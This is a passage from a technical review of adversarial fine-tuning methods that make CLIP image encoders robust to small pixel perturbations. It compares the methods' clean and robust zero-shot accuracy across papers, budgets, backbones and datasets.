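L = Σᵢ [ ‖f(zᵢ) − f₀(xᵢ)‖² − λ · log( exp( cos(f(zᵢ), g(tᵢ)) / τ ) / Σⱼ exp( cos(f(zᵢ), g(tⱼ)) / τ ) ) ]

with λ = 10. The first term is FARE's feature matching. The second is low when each attacked image is closer to its own caption than to the other captions in the batch. The attack maximises the whole sum. Each batch brings new captions, so over the whole training the second term involves far more directions of the embedding space than 1,000 fixed prompts do.

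The paper supports the choice of captions with a measurement on 10,000 ImageNet images. An attack on the class prompt lowered the images' average cosine similarity to that prompt from 0.285 to 0.120, but lowered their similarity to the caption only from 0.313 to 0.203. The paper concludes that attacks based on labels do not account for the rest of the image. But an attack on the caption alone lowered the caption similarity to 0.100 and the prompt similarity only to 0.199. Each attack mainly reduces similarity to the text it targets, so training on captions alone might leave class prompts less well protected.

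The table shows the effects of the text and the penalty separately. It gives accuracy in percent for ViT-B/16 trained at 4/255, and the last two columns are means over 16 zero-shot datasets. The attack is the first two parts of AutoAttack.

| Loss | ImageNet, clean | Zero-shot, clean | Zero-shot, attacked at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels (TeCoA) | 63.3 | 43.3 | 21.8 |
| Feature matching (FARE) | 50.6 | 50.3 | 22.4 |
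| Feature matching and labels | 58.0 | 49.7 | 23.3 |
| Feature matching and captions (QT-AFT) | 51.9 | 51.6 | 25.8 |

Adding feature matching to TeCoA's labels raises zero-shot clean accuracy by 6.4 points. Replacing the labels with captions then adds 1.9 points of clean accuracy and 2.5 of robust accuracy. Feature matching therefore accounts for about three quarters of QT-AFT's clean gain over TeCoA. The paper doesn't report accuracy for captions without feature matching, which would test the argument directly.

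QT-AFT's captions improve robustness over FARE more reliably than they improve clean accuracy. QT-AFT's clean lead over FARE is 1.3 points in the table, but 0.6 and −0.4 points in two other sets of measurements in the paper. With ViT-L/14, QT-AFT leads FARE on clean images by 57.2% to 54.5% but trails it under attack by 24.7% to 25.5%. The deficit under attack comes entirely from PCAM, a two-class set of tissue images, where FARE scores 48.0% with and without attacks, as it would if it gave every image the same class. Without PCAM, QT-AFT leads under attack by 24.3% to 23.5%.

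To find out which words matter, the researchers removed parts of the captions and trained again. Captions reduced to their nouns gave 51.1% clean and 25.6% robust accuracy, almost the same as full captions. Captions without nouns gave 49.9% and 23.2%, and captions with their words in random order gave 49.9% and 24.0%. A list of the things in the picture therefore seems to provide most of the benefit. Leaving out adjectives and adverbs lowered robust accuracy by 1.5 points, so the paper puts more weight on words other than nouns. This drop may be chance, because changing λ from 10 to 5 or 15 lowered robust accuracy by about as much, with no clear trend.

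Some of the test samples also contain very few images. Removing the nouns raised robust accuracy on DTD, the texture dataset, from 14.6% to 20.8%, which the paper attributes to DTD's class names being adjectives. But QT-AFT's percentages on DTD are all multiples of 1/96, so the improvement is evidently six images out of 96.

### Several descriptions for each class

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (SAFT), keep the class labels but replace the single prompt with five descriptions of the class. They began by testing ordinary attacks on six animal classes. The attacks lowered every image's similarity to the standard prompt, but lowered similarity to longer descriptions of the same class for only 64.8% of the images. Zhang and colleagues infer that such attacks are too narrow to train on. The test is only suggestive, because it ignores the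 other classes. An image can move closer to the description of its own class and still be misclassified if it moves even closer to another class's description.

One version, SAFT-L, uses descriptions that a language model generated in answer to "What does a [class] look like?". The other, SAFT-M, uses descriptions from GPT-4o-mini, which also received five training images of each class. These models sometimes produce false details, so a filter uses CLIP's text encoder to rank the descriptions by cosine similarity to the class name and keeps the top five. This removes off-topic descriptions but doesn't check facts, so a false sentence about dogs may still pass if it is similar enough to "dog".

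With K descriptions t₁ to t_K of the correct class, the basic loss is

L = −(1/K) Σₖ cos( f(z), g(tₖ) )

The attack raises this loss and training lowers it. Write u for the image embedding and sₖ for the description embeddings, all scaled to length one. Then

(1/K) Σₖ u · sₖ = u · ( (1/K) Σₖ sₖ )

The five descriptions therefore have the same effect as a single point at their average. TinyImageNet still has only 200 such points, and their differences span at most 199 of the 512 dimensions, as with class prompts. SAFT may place the points better, but its text loss leaves as many directions unconstrained as TeCoA's does. QT-AFT's captions differ from image to image, so they don't have this limit.

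Zhang and colleagues used the loss of TGA-ZSR, which includes penalties for changes to the original model's attention maps. Comparing their results with those of TGA-ZSR therefore isolates the effect of the descriptions. The table gives means in percent over 15 zero-shot datasets for ViT-B/32, trained on TinyImageNet and attacked at 1/255.

| Method | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 43.08 | 26.00 | 23.64 |
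| TGA-ZSR | 54.58 | 31.50 | 28.89 |
| SAFT-L without the filter | 54.49 | 33.64 | not given |
| SAFT-L | 55.27 | 35.35 | 30.06 |
| SAFT-M | 56.01 | 33.78 | not given |

The attention penalties raise clean accuracy by 11.5 points, and the descriptions raise it by another 0.7 or 1.4 points. The standard deviation between runs is 0.5 to 0.6 points, so the smaller gain could be due to chance. Without the filter, clean accuracy does not improve.

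The gain in robustness is 3.9 points under PGD but only 1.2 under AutoAttack. The PGD results also vary erratically with the number of descriptions per class, as TGA-ZSR's did when its weights changed slightly. On TinyImageNet and three other datasets, mean robust accuracy was 50.8% with two descriptions, 43.9% with three, 45.4% with four, 53.2% with five and 48.6% with six. Clean accuracy stayed between 76.6% and 77.8%. It's hard to see why adding a third description would lower robust accuracy and adding a fifth would raise it so much. Zhang and colleagues chose five because of these results, and three of the four datasets are among their zero-shot test sets.

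They also tested 13 wordings of the class prompt to see whether varied descriptions make the encoder less dependent on one phrase. SAFT-L's robust accuracy was 4.8 to 7.0 points higher than TGA-ZSR's on every wording. The lead was 6.4 points on the one wording that TGA-ZSR had trained on, where it should have been smallest if the descriptions mainly reduced dependence on wording.

With ImageNet as the source dataset, SAFT-M had a clean accuracy of 63.69%, against 62.43% for TGA-ZSR and 53.58% for TeCoA. Its robust accuracy under PGD was 31.67%, close to TeCoA's 31.29%. Most of the ten-point gain in clean accuracy over TeCoA again comes with TGA-ZSR's loss, and Zhang and colleagues tested these models only with PGD.

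### Web images with their own texts

AdvFLYP ("adversarially finetune like you pretrain"), the method of Xing and colleagues, changes the images as well as the texts. It aims to continue CLIP's original training with attacked images. OpenAI hasn't released CLIP's training data, so Xing and colleagues randomly drew one million image-text pairs from LAION-400M, a public collection of web images and their accompanying texts.

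Each batch contains N = 256 pairs. With sᵢⱼ for the cosine similarity between attacked image i and text j, the loss is

L = −(1/2N) Σᵢ [ log( exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) ) + log( exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼᵢ/τ) ) ]

The first logarithm trains the model to find the right text for each image, and the second trains it to find the right image for each text. Every image serves as a wrong answer for the other 255 texts, so PGD has to optimise the changes to all 256 images together. The method trains only the image encoder. The basic version has no penalty, and the full version adds a feature penalty and a prediction penalty.

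Xing and colleagues also ran several controls. The table gives mean accuracy (%) over 14 zero-shot datasets for ViT-B/32, trained and attacked at 1/255. The original CLIP scores 62.03% on clean images.

| Training data | Loss | Penalties | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet with class prompts | TeCoA | none | 51.35 | 32.17 |
| ImageNet with class prompts | contrastive | none | 51.66 | 31.23 |
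| One million web pairs | contrastive | none | 54.27 | 34.94 |
| ImageNet with class prompts | TeCoA | both | 54.22 | 33.88 |
| ImageNet with generated captions | contrastive | both | not given | 36.93 |
| 100,000 web pairs | contrastive | both | 53.66 | 31.79 |
| One million web pairs | contrastive | both | 55.84 | 37.74 |

Web data without penalties recovers 27% of the clean accuracy that TeCoA loses. The two penalties recover the same share with the original training data, though in this comparison web data improves robustness slightly more. Combining web data with the penalties recovers 42%, less than the sum of the separate effects, which suggests that they make up for some of the same loss.

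The second row shows that the contrastive loss isn't the source of the gain. On ImageNet with class prompts, it gave almost the same clean accuracy as TeCoA's loss and slightly lower robustness. However, the control is flawed because, with 1,000 classes and batches of 256, an image has about a 22% chance of sharing its class with another image in the batch. When that happens, its correct prompt also counts as a wrong answer. A version that ignored such duplicates might have done a little better.

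Most of the gain in robustness seems to come from the texts. With both penalties, generated captions for ImageNet raised robust accuracy from 33.88% to 36.93%, and switching to web images and their texts added only another 0.8 points. Captions added a similar 2.5 points in QT-AFT. Xing and colleagues don't report clean accuracy for the captioned ImageNet, so it is unclear how much of the gain in clean accuracy comes from the texts and how much from the images.

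Results on individual datasets partly fit the idea that missing texts cause the forgetting. On Stanford Cars, web data without penalties recovers 60% of the accuracy that TeCoA loses, perhaps because texts on the web often name makes and models. On flower species, it recovers only 6%. On Oxford Pets, accuracy is lower with web data (79.69%) than with TeCoA (82.01%), which also fits the idea, since ImageNet's labels include many dog breeds. Accuracy on EuroSAT's satellite images is also lower with web data, at 23.79% compared with 26.97% for TeCoA.

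A plot of clean and robust accuracy against the number of training pairs shows both rising steadily. Going from 100,000 pairs to one million raised the full method's clean accuracy by 2.2 points and its robust accuracy by 5.9. Training on the smaller set with both penalties gives lower clean accuracy than training on the larger set with neither. If every further tenfold increase added another 2.2 points, matching the original CLIP's clean accuracy would take about 700 million pairs, more than the 400 million used to train CLIP. This projection rests on only two data points, but it suggests that recovering the remaining clean accuracy through data alone would take a very large number of pairs.

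Batch sizes below 256 lowered both clean and robust accuracy, while batch sizes of 512 and 1,024 raised clean accuracy but lowered robust accuracy. Xing and colleagues suspect that attacks on larger batches are harder to optimise and therefore weaker, which would make the training closer to ordinary fine-tuning.

### Moving the texts apart

Some methods keep the class names but move their embeddings. LAAT, which Li and colleagues proposed in 2024, pushes the class embeddings away from one another and then trains the image encoder to match the spread-out embeddings.

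A little geometry shows why this should help against attacks. Suppose an image's embedding coincides with the text embedding of its class, and the text of another class has cosine similarity c to it. The correct class then leads by 1 − c, and the two texts are √(2 − 2c) apart. To erase the lead, an attack must move the image embedding by at least

(1 − c) / √(2 − 2c) = √( (1 − c)/2 )

For two texts with a similarity of 0.8, this distance is 0.32. If the anchors are at right angles (c = 0), the distance is 0.71, so the attack has to push more than twice as far.

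Ma, Cheng and colleagues (2024) argue in *TIMA* that spreading the texts apart lowers clean accuracy. In the original CLIP, "cat" lies close to "dog" and "car" close to "truck". Their similarity tables for the ten CIFAR10 classes show that LAAT largely destroys these relations, and they attribute LAAT's weak performance on clean images to this loss. The explanation is plausible, because an encoder that must place cats and dogs far apart has no natural place for an animal that resembles both. However, the tables don't measure how much the changed relations lower accuracy.

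Their own method, TIMA (text-image mutual awareness), also spreads the texts, but with a restraint. For class embeddings tⱼ, the text loss is

L = Σⱼ [ Σₖ≠ⱼ 1 / (1 + ‖tⱼ − tₖ‖²) + Rⱼ ]

The fractions shrink as the text embeddings move apart. The term Rⱼ is class j's part of a KL divergence between predictions for clean images made with the original text embeddings and those made with the adjusted ones. Both sets of predictions use the frozen image encoder. This is prediction matching again, but the text embeddings change instead of the image encoder.

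On the image side, TIMA asks for more than a correct answer. The correct class y must lead a wrong class k by a margin of

m · (1 − cos(t_y, tₖ))

where m sets the overall size. The frozen image encoder's embedding of the clean image determines which wrong classes are similar enough to receive this adjusted margin. Ma and colleagues describe the rule as demanding a larger lead over similar classes, but the formula demands a smaller one. With m at 0.1, the required lead is 0.02 over a class with a similarity of 0.8 and 0.05 over one with a similarity of 0.5. The smaller demand is the sensible one for preserving the original's structure, since an image of a dog can't lead "wolf" by as much as it leads "teapot" without moving away from both animals.

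Ma and colleagues report that TIMA improves on existing methods in both clean and robust accuracy after training on TinyImageNet. The gain doesn't come from better texts alone, because both halves of the method use frozen parts of the original CLIP as a reference.

### Class hierarchies

Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models*, add more general names above each class. A wolf is also a canine, a mammal and an animal. For ImageNet, these names come from WordNet, a database of relations between words, and the method uses up to five levels of them. At the higher levels, it averages the embeddings of the batch's images that have the same parent class and compares the average with the parent's text. The main part of the loss is a weighted sum over the levels l:

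L = Σₗ ( 1 − l/6 ) · Lₗ, for l = 0 to 5

Each Lₗ is a cross-entropy like TeCoA's. The original classes (l = 0) have weight 1, and the most general ones have weight 1/6. The attack maximises the whole sum and also makes small changes to the texts.

The hierarchy restores some of the information about how classes are related that plain labels discard. Moving wolf images towards "fox" raises the loss mainly at the lowest level, because both are canines, while moving them towards "teapot" raises it at higher levels too. AGFT gets similar information from the original CLIP's probabilities, whereas here it comes from a dictionary and the loss doesn't use the frozen encoder.

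The method also maps all embeddings into hyperbolic space, a curved space that grows fast enough with distance from the centre to fit a branching tree with little distortion. Extra terms keep general names nearer the centre than specific ones. Dong and colleagues argue that this gives the classifier margins of very different sizes, and that attacks which must overcome all these margins are more useful for training.

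They fine-tuned ViT-B/32 on ImageNet at four budgets and attacked each model at its training budget. The table gives means in percent over 15 datasets, including ImageNet. The original CLIP scores 64.90% on clean images.

| Budget | TeCoA, clean | Hierarchy, clean | Share recovered | TeCoA, AutoAttack | Hierarchy, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 52.62 | 62.14 | 78% | 37.62 | 42.72 |
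| 2/255 | 49.10 | 52.27 | 20% | 25.33 | 29.49 |
| 3/255 | 42.90 | 44.30 | 6% | 17.94 | 19.98 |
| 4/255 | 37.67 | 38.75 | 4% | 12.96 | 14.71 |

This is the best evidence at 1/255 that structure in the texts can replace a penalty. The method recovers more than three quarters of the clean accuracy that TeCoA loses, and its robust accuracy is five points higher than TeCoA's. Using five different class trees instead of one raises clean accuracy a little further, to 62.49%.

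The clean gain nearly disappears at larger budgets. A hierarchy may prevent forgetting but fail to offset the larger changes that stronger attacks force on the encoder. Alternatively, something in the training settings may have held back every method at these budgets. In the same experiments, FARE's clean accuracy at 4/255 is 37.95%, hardly better than TeCoA's, whereas Schlarmann and colleagues' own FARE model with this encoder and budget reached 48.6% on a similar set of tests.

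The result at 1/255 also doesn't isolate the effect of the texts. Besides changing the class names, the method changes TeCoA's geometry and attack, and it trains the last layer of the text encoder.

### The remaining tie to the original encoder

QT-AFT, SAFT and TIMA all keep an explicit penalty for departing from the original CLIP, and they depend on it for clean accuracy. In the experiments that separate the penalty's effect from that of the texts, the penalty adds several times as much clean accuracy. The texts mainly improve robustness.

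AdvFLYP without penalties is also tied to the original embedding space, though less obviously, because its text encoder stays frozen and each caption's embedding therefore doesn't change. When Xing and colleagues trained the text encoder as well, the full method's clean accuracy fell from 55.84% to 53.81%, and its accuracy under AutoAttack from 37.74% to 33.89%.

Matching an image's embedding to a caption constrains it much less than matching it to the image's original embedding. In *Quality Text, Robust Vision*, the average cosine similarity between clean images and captions is 0.313, an angle of about 72 degrees. Many different image embeddings are equally close to a caption, and the contrastive loss distinguishes them only by their similarity to the other texts in the batch. Feature matching gives each image a single target point, which may be why a feature penalty still adds about three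 points of clean accuracy to AdvFLYP, even with a million varied texts.

Xing and colleagues also fine-tuned CLIP without attacks, once on 100,000 image-text pairs from the web and once on 100,000 labelled ImageNet images. Mean clean accuracy was 62.14% with the web pairs and 60.46% with ImageNet, compared with 62.03% for the original CLIP, so ordinary fine-tuning on web data did not reduce accuracy. When the training included attacks, AdvFLYP without penalties still lost almost eight points. These results indicate that varied data can replace the regularizer in protecting against narrow supervision, but most of the loss comes from the attacks, and a penalty still helps to reduce that part.

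Only the class hierarchy result suggests that tying the model to the frozen encoder may be unnecessary, since the hierarchy recovers most of the lost accuracy at 1/255 without using that encoder. Training with the same loss plus a feature penalty, and again with ordinary geometry, would show whether the hierarchy makes the tie unnecessary.

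## How much clean accuracy does each method recover, and at what cost in robustness?

Each group tested its method with its own choice of source dataset, test datasets and attack, so figures from different papers are hard to compare. In October 2026, Cui and colleagues tested seven methods the same way. They fine-tuned ViT-B/32 on ImageNet at 2/255, using each method's own training recipe. They measured clean accuracy on 16 datasets and robust accuracy at 2/255 under two of AutoAttack's attacks. The first two columns of figures are means in percent.

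| Method | Clean | Attacked at 2/255 | Share recovered | Share recovered without ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 65.60 | 0.35 | – | – |
| TeCoA | 49.20 | 26.33 | 0% | 0% |
| TGA-ZSR | 52.57 | 29.32 | 21% | 15% |
| PMG-AFT | 54.08 | 31.99 | 30% | 28% |
| QT-AFT | 56.07 | 29.86 | 42% | 43% |
| AGFT | 56.35 | 33.60 | 44% | 43% |
| FARE | 57.09 | 29.34 | 48% | 49% |
| TRAG | 59.60 | 35.09 | 63% | 59% |

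TeCoA loses 16.4 points of clean accuracy, and FARE recovers 7.9 of them, a share of 48%. The last column leaves out ImageNet because accuracy on the source dataset isn't zero-shot accuracy. TRAG and TGA-ZSR both train on ImageNet's labels and score about 71% there, roughly nine points more than the original CLIP, and these scores raise their means. Without ImageNet, TRAG's share falls to 59% and TGA-ZSR's to 15%, while FARE's hardly changes.

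Two more of the 16 datasets, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, contain new pictures of ImageNet's classes, so the fine-tuning had a prompt for every class in them. Excluding these too lowers TRAG's share to 55% and TGA-ZSR's to 9%, while FARE's stays at 48%. TRAG's lead over FARE in clean accuracy shrinks from 2.5 points to 1.2. Cui and colleagues also designed TRAG and AGFT, the two most robust methods in the table, so results from other groups are an important check.

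### Robustness compared with TeCoA and with other methods

The regularized methods in the table all have higher robust accuracy than TeCoA, by 3.0 to 8.8 points. Part of this gain comes from their higher clean accuracy. An image counts as robustly classified only if the encoder also classifies the unmodified image correctly, so an encoder with higher clean accuracy has more images that it could still classify correctly under attack.

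Dividing robust accuracy by clean accuracy roughly estimates the share of correctly classified images that stay correct under attack. This share is 54% for TeCoA, 53% for QT-AFT and 51% for FARE, but 59% or 60% for PMG-AFT, AGFT and TRAG. FARE's encoder is no harder to fool than TeCoA's on the images it classifies correctly. Its robust accuracy is higher because it classifies more clean images correctly. TRAG and the methods that penalise changes in predictions also make correct predictions harder to change.

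Among the regularized methods, FARE has 0.7 points more clean accuracy than AGFT but 4.3 points less robust accuracy. Switching from AGFT to FARE therefore loses almost six points of robust accuracy for each point of clean accuracy gained, or about four if ImageNet is left out. AGFT beats TeCoA, TGA-ZSR, PMG-AFT and QT-AFT on both measures, so among the methods older than TRAG, only FARE and AGFT present a trade-off at this budget. TRAG beats both of them on both measures.

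### The effect of the attack budget

Cui and colleagues repeated the comparison at other budgets, attacking each encoder at the budget used to train it. The table gives mean accuracy in percent over the same 16 datasets, including ImageNet.

| Method | Clean, 1/255 | Attacked, 1/255 | Share, 1/255 | Clean, 4/255 | Attacked, 4/255 | Share, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 56.31 | 38.43 | 0% | 37.45 | 13.95 | 0% |
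| TGA-ZSR | 58.37 | 37.66 | 22% | 43.86 | 18.71 | 23% |
| PMG-AFT | 59.58 | 42.72 | 35% | 42.01 | 17.59 | 16% |
| QT-AFT | 61.03 | 39.55 | 51% | 48.00 | 18.66 | 37% |
| AGFT | 60.94 | 43.18 | 50% | 48.97 | 21.41 | 41% |
| FARE | 61.90 | 38.66 | 60% | 47.74 | 17.88 | 37% |
| TRAG | 63.66 | 44.39 | 79% | 54.55 | 22.18 | 61% |

As the budget grows, most methods recover a smaller share of the clean accuracy that TeCoA loses, but every method recovers more points because TeCoA's loss triples from 9.3 points to 28.2. PMG-AFT's share drops most steeply, to less than half.

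The choice between FARE and AGFT also depends on the budget. FARE has one point more clean accuracy at 1/255, and the two are level at 3/255. At 4/255, FARE trails by 1.2 points on clean images and 3.5 points under attack. It may lose its advantage at large budgets because its loss does little to limit clean drift early in training there. At 1/255, FARE is only 0.2 points more robust than TeCoA, and TGA-ZSR is 0.8 points less robust.

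A developer can also give up the recovered clean accuracy to train against larger attacks. TeCoA trained at 1/255, AGFT at 2/255 and TRAG at 3/255 all have a mean clean accuracy of about 56.3%, so TRAG matches TeCoA on ordinary images after training against changes three times as large.

### The effect of the backbone

The next table gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy, for three other CLIP image encoders at 2/255. RN101 is a convolutional network, and the other two are vision transformers like ViT-B/32.

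| Method | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | RN101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 53.38 / 30.18 | 64.12 / 39.99 | 31.65 / 16.45 |
| TGA-ZSR | 53.23 / 33.02 | 60.82 / 40.34 | not given |
| PMG-AFT | 55.58 / 31.21 | 63.85 / 43.40 | 47.01 / 27.69 |
| AGFT | 58.68 / 36.25 | 67.37 / 46.78 | 51.15 / 28.82 |
| QT-AFT | 60.05 / 33.35 | 69.05 / 45.36 | 45.46 / 21.64 |
| FARE | 60.28 / 32.69 | 69.06 / 45.03 | 51.87 / 20.26 |
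| TRAG | 62.95 / 39.08 | 70.78 / 49.54 | 55.39 / 29.54 |

FARE looks better on larger transformers. On ViT-L/14, its accuracy is 1.7 points higher than AGFT's on clean images and 1.8 points lower under attack, so it loses about one point of robustness for each point of clean accuracy it gains. PMG-AFT and TGA-ZSR have lower clean accuracy than TeCoA on this encoder, by 0.3 and 3.3 points. On RN101, FARE is almost nine points less robust than AGFT.

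TeCoA's clean accuracy drops sharply on RN101, where PMG-AFT scores 15 points higher and AGFT almost 20. But both methods had lower clean accuracy than TeCoA in the earlier AGFT experiments on RN50×4, another convolutional network. Those experiments used a perturbation budget of 1/255, which may explain some of the reversal, but there are too few results on convolutional networks to rank the methods generally.

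The ranking changes again on CoCa, a larger vision-language model that also learned a shared embedding space for images and texts. After fine-tuning on captioned images from the web, FARE's mean classification accuracy was 69.61% on clean images and 44.06% under attack, compared with 65.24% and 39.95% for AGFT. FARE beat AGFT by more than four points on both measures, whereas on ViT-B/32 its clean accuracy was slightly higher but its robustness was lower.

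### The effect of the source dataset

Cui and colleagues also fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/16 on CC3M, a large collection of captioned web images, and the methods ranked in nearly the same order as after fine-tuning on ImageNet. TRAG remained first on both measures, with mean accuracies of 61.79% on clean images and 35.05% under attack. QT-AFT (59.98%) and FARE (59.37%) came next on clean images, and AGFT (33.90%) came second under attack. Almost all the means were lower than after fine-tuning on ImageNet, but the comparison slightly favours ImageNet because it is one of the 16 test datasets.

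The much smaller TinyImageNet gives a different picture. In the experiments of Yu and colleagues at 1/255, FARE's mean clean accuracy of 59.85% recovered 75% of TeCoA's loss, but its robust accuracy under PGD was only 18.25%, against TeCoA's 28.06%. Xing, Zhao and Sebe found a similar deficit with the same source dataset. (Yu and colleagues give FARE a higher accuracy under AutoAttack, 19.78%, than under PGD. The stronger attack should normally give the lower figure, so the two tests may have used different FARE models.)

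FARE's robustness deficit of almost ten points in these experiments seems to come from the source dataset rather than from the weak training attack, which used only two PGD steps per image. Zhang and colleagues describe the same kind of light training, with two PGD steps and a budget of 1/255, but they also ran it on ImageNet. There, FARE scored 58.29% on clean images and 30.86% under PGD, while TeCoA scored 53.58% and 31.29%, so FARE's robustness deficit was only 0.4 points. FARE learns from images alone, so it may need a larger variety of them than a method that also has labels.

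TeCoA also benefits from a larger source dataset. In the same paper, one epoch on ImageNet gave it about ten points more clean zero-shot accuracy and five points more robust accuracy than ten epochs on TinyImageNet, for a similar amount of training. The larger dataset thus added as much clean accuracy without any regularizer as TRAG adds in the main comparison. The two evaluations differ in one of 15 test datasets, which is too little to explain such a gain.

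### The same method in different hands

PMG-AFT had 8.7 points more clean accuracy than TeCoA when its developers, Wang and colleagues, ran both methods. When Yu and colleagues ran them with the same encoder, source dataset and budget, the difference was 0.8 points. The table compares three methods with TeCoA in different groups' experiments. Each cell gives the method's difference from TeCoA in clean accuracy, then in robust accuracy, both in points.

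| Group | Source dataset and budget | PMG-AFT | FARE | TGA-ZSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | TinyImageNet, 1/255 | +8.7 / +5.1 | – | – |
| Yu and colleagues | TinyImageNet, 1/255 | +0.8 / +4.5 | +14.0 / −9.8 | +10.6 / +14.0 |
| Zhang and colleagues | TinyImageNet, 1/255 | −5.7 / +1.5 | – | +11.5 / +5.5 |
| Zhang and colleagues | ImageNet, 1/255 | +1.4 / +1.5 | +4.7 / −0.4 | +8.9 / −2.3 |
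| Cui and colleagues | ImageNet, 1/255 | +3.3 / +4.3 | +5.6 / +0.2 | +2.1 / −0.8 |
| *Quality Text, Robust Vision* | ImageNet, 4/255 (ViT-B/16) | −0.2 / +1.8 | +7.0 / +0.6 | +7.8 / −11.5 |

PMG-AFT improves robustness in every row, but its effect on clean accuracy ranges from a gain of 8.7 points to a loss of 5.7. The 5.7-point loss probably reflects a poor training run. In that run, PMG-AFT scored only 47.36% on clean images from TinyImageNet, whose labels it had trained on, while Yu and colleagues measured 67.11%. TeCoA's accuracy on TinyImageNet also varies, from 48.83% in Wang and colleagues' experiments to 63.97% in Yu and colleagues', although both describe nearly the same training.

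FARE shows the reverse pattern. It gains at least 4.7 points of clean accuracy in every row, and on ImageNet its robustness is always within a point of TeCoA's at these budgets. Two groups also got similar absolute results for FARE on overlapping sets of test data. With ViT-B/32 trained on ImageNet at 1/255, it lost 3.6 points of clean accuracy in experiments by its developers, Schlarmann and colleagues, and 3.7 in experiments by Cui and colleagues.

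TGA-ZSR's robustness varies the most, from 14 points above TeCoA to more than 11 below. Part of this spread comes from the attack used, since the largest gain is under PGD, which seems to overstate that model's robustness. The largest loss comes from a model that does not seem to have been trained successfully, since it scores 83.4% on clean ImageNet images but only 0.2% on EuroSAT and 15.1% on Caltech101, where most other methods score over 70%.

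Results can differ even between papers from the same group. In their AGFT paper, Cui and colleagues reported clean accuracy 1.9 points lower for TGA-ZSR than for TeCoA, with ImageNet as the source dataset and a budget of 1/255. In the TRAG paper, TGA-ZSR is 2.1 points higher. The test data explain part of the change, because the later paper dropped the tissue images of PCAM and added ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, which favour TGA-ZSR.

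### The effect of the training recipe

The recipes differ mainly in how they divide their computation between attacks and weight updates. TeCoA makes ten passes through ImageNet with two attack steps per image in each pass, while FARE makes two passes with ten steps. Both use 20 attack steps per image in total, but TeCoA makes five times as many weight updates, against weaker attacks. TRAG is in between, with five passes of five steps each.

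Extra attack steps matter most at large budgets. With a step size of 1/255, an attack that starts from the clean image can reach the limit of a 1/255 budget in one step and use the second to correct pixels moved in the wrong direction. At a budget of 4/255, two steps reach only half the limit. Training would then prepare the encoder for attacks smaller than the stated budget, unless the developer used larger steps.

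The optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, also matters. TeCoA originally used stochastic gradient descent, which moves each weight in proportion to its gradient. FARE, QT-AFT and TRAG use AdamW, which divides each weight's change by the size of its recent gradients. Weights with small gradients therefore also move noticeably, and the encoder can adapt in fewer updates. The same learning rate produces different step sizes with the two optimizers, so copying it between them can produce a badly trained baseline.

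Schlarmann and colleagues measured the combined effect by retraining TeCoA with FARE's recipe at 1/255. The table compares their model with the one TeCoA's developers released. All values are percentages, and the last three columns are means over 13 datasets.

| Model | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked at 1/255 | Zero-shot, clean | Zero-shot, attacked at 1/255 | Zero-shot, attacked at 2/255 |
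|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 62.2 | 0.0 | 64.1 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA, released model | 54.6 | 35.8 | 50.3 | 38.2 | 27.1 |
| TeCoA, retrained | 70.3 | 53.2 | 53.1 | 38.2 | 26.6 |
| FARE | 62.1 | 32.9 | 60.5 | 38.0 | 20.1 |

The new recipe raised TeCoA's ImageNet accuracy by 15.7 points on clean images and 17.4 under attack. On the zero-shot datasets, it raised clean accuracy by 2.8 points and left robust accuracy at 1/255 unchanged. Without any regularizer, it recovered 20% of the zero-shot clean accuracy the released model had lost, about the same share as TGA-ZSR in the main comparison.

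The share recovered therefore depends on how well TeCoA was trained. FARE recovers 74% of the clean accuracy lost by the released TeCoA model but 67% of that lost by the retrained one. The same problem affects the comparison at 2/255, where TeCoA used its own recipe and scored only 55.66% on clean ImageNet images. If a better recipe added 2.8 points to TeCoA's mean there too, FARE's share would fall from 48% to 37% and TRAG's from 63% to 56%. The ablation of TRAG's penalty compares it with other penalties but includes no run without a penalty, so it doesn't show how much of TRAG's gain comes from the recipe.

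### Where little accuracy returns

The mean covers 16 datasets whose results differ widely. The table gives clean accuracy in percent from the comparison at 2/255, ordered by the share that TRAG recovers.

| Dataset | CLIP | TeCoA | AGFT | FARE | TRAG | TRAG's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR100 (everyday objects and animals) | 62.56 | 40.84 | 58.22 | 57.50 | 62.32 | 99% |
| Stanford Cars | 58.62 | 25.28 | 41.01 | 48.71 | 45.29 | 60% |
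| Food101 (dishes) | 83.51 | 41.83 | 59.22 | 64.72 | 62.78 | 50% |
| DTD (textures) | 41.38 | 30.74 | 33.24 | 34.04 | 35.00 | 40% |
| Flowers102 (flower species) | 66.15 | 42.86 | 45.59 | 52.23 | 49.93 | 30% |
| FGVC Aircraft (aircraft models) | 19.17 | 11.25 | 13.47 | 14.94 | 13.47 | 28% |
| EuroSAT (satellite pictures) | 43.72 | 19.59 | 19.29 | 17.59 | 22.80 | 13% |

FARE has the highest clean accuracy of all seven methods on cars, dishes, flowers and aircraft, although TRAG has the higher mean. These datasets consist of similar classes that ImageNet's labels mostly don't distinguish. FARE's equal penalty in all directions seems to preserve fine distinctions better than TRAG's penalty and label loss, which both depend on ImageNet's class names.

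Clean accuracy recovers least on EuroSAT. PMG-AFT does best, with 22.90%, while FARE, QT-AFT, AGFT and TGA-ZSR all score lower than TeCoA. QT-AFT's 11.13% is close to random guessing among EuroSAT's ten classes. Under attack, no method scores above 12%, so none of these encoders is useful for satellite images that someone might have altered.

After adversarial fine-tuning, a model can have high clean accuracy on EuroSAT but little robustness. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned on ImageNet and measured 39.54% clean accuracy on EuroSAT for TGA-ZSR, nearly twice TeCoA's 20.07%. Under PGD at 1/255, TGA-ZSR's accuracy fell to 7.36% and TeCoA's to 12.23%. EuroSAT images are very different from ImageNet's, so TGA-ZSR's encoder may have kept the original CLIP encoder's behaviour on them, including its vulnerability to attack.

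### Training time and memory

Cui and colleagues also measured the cost of fine-tuning ViT-B/32 on ImageNet.

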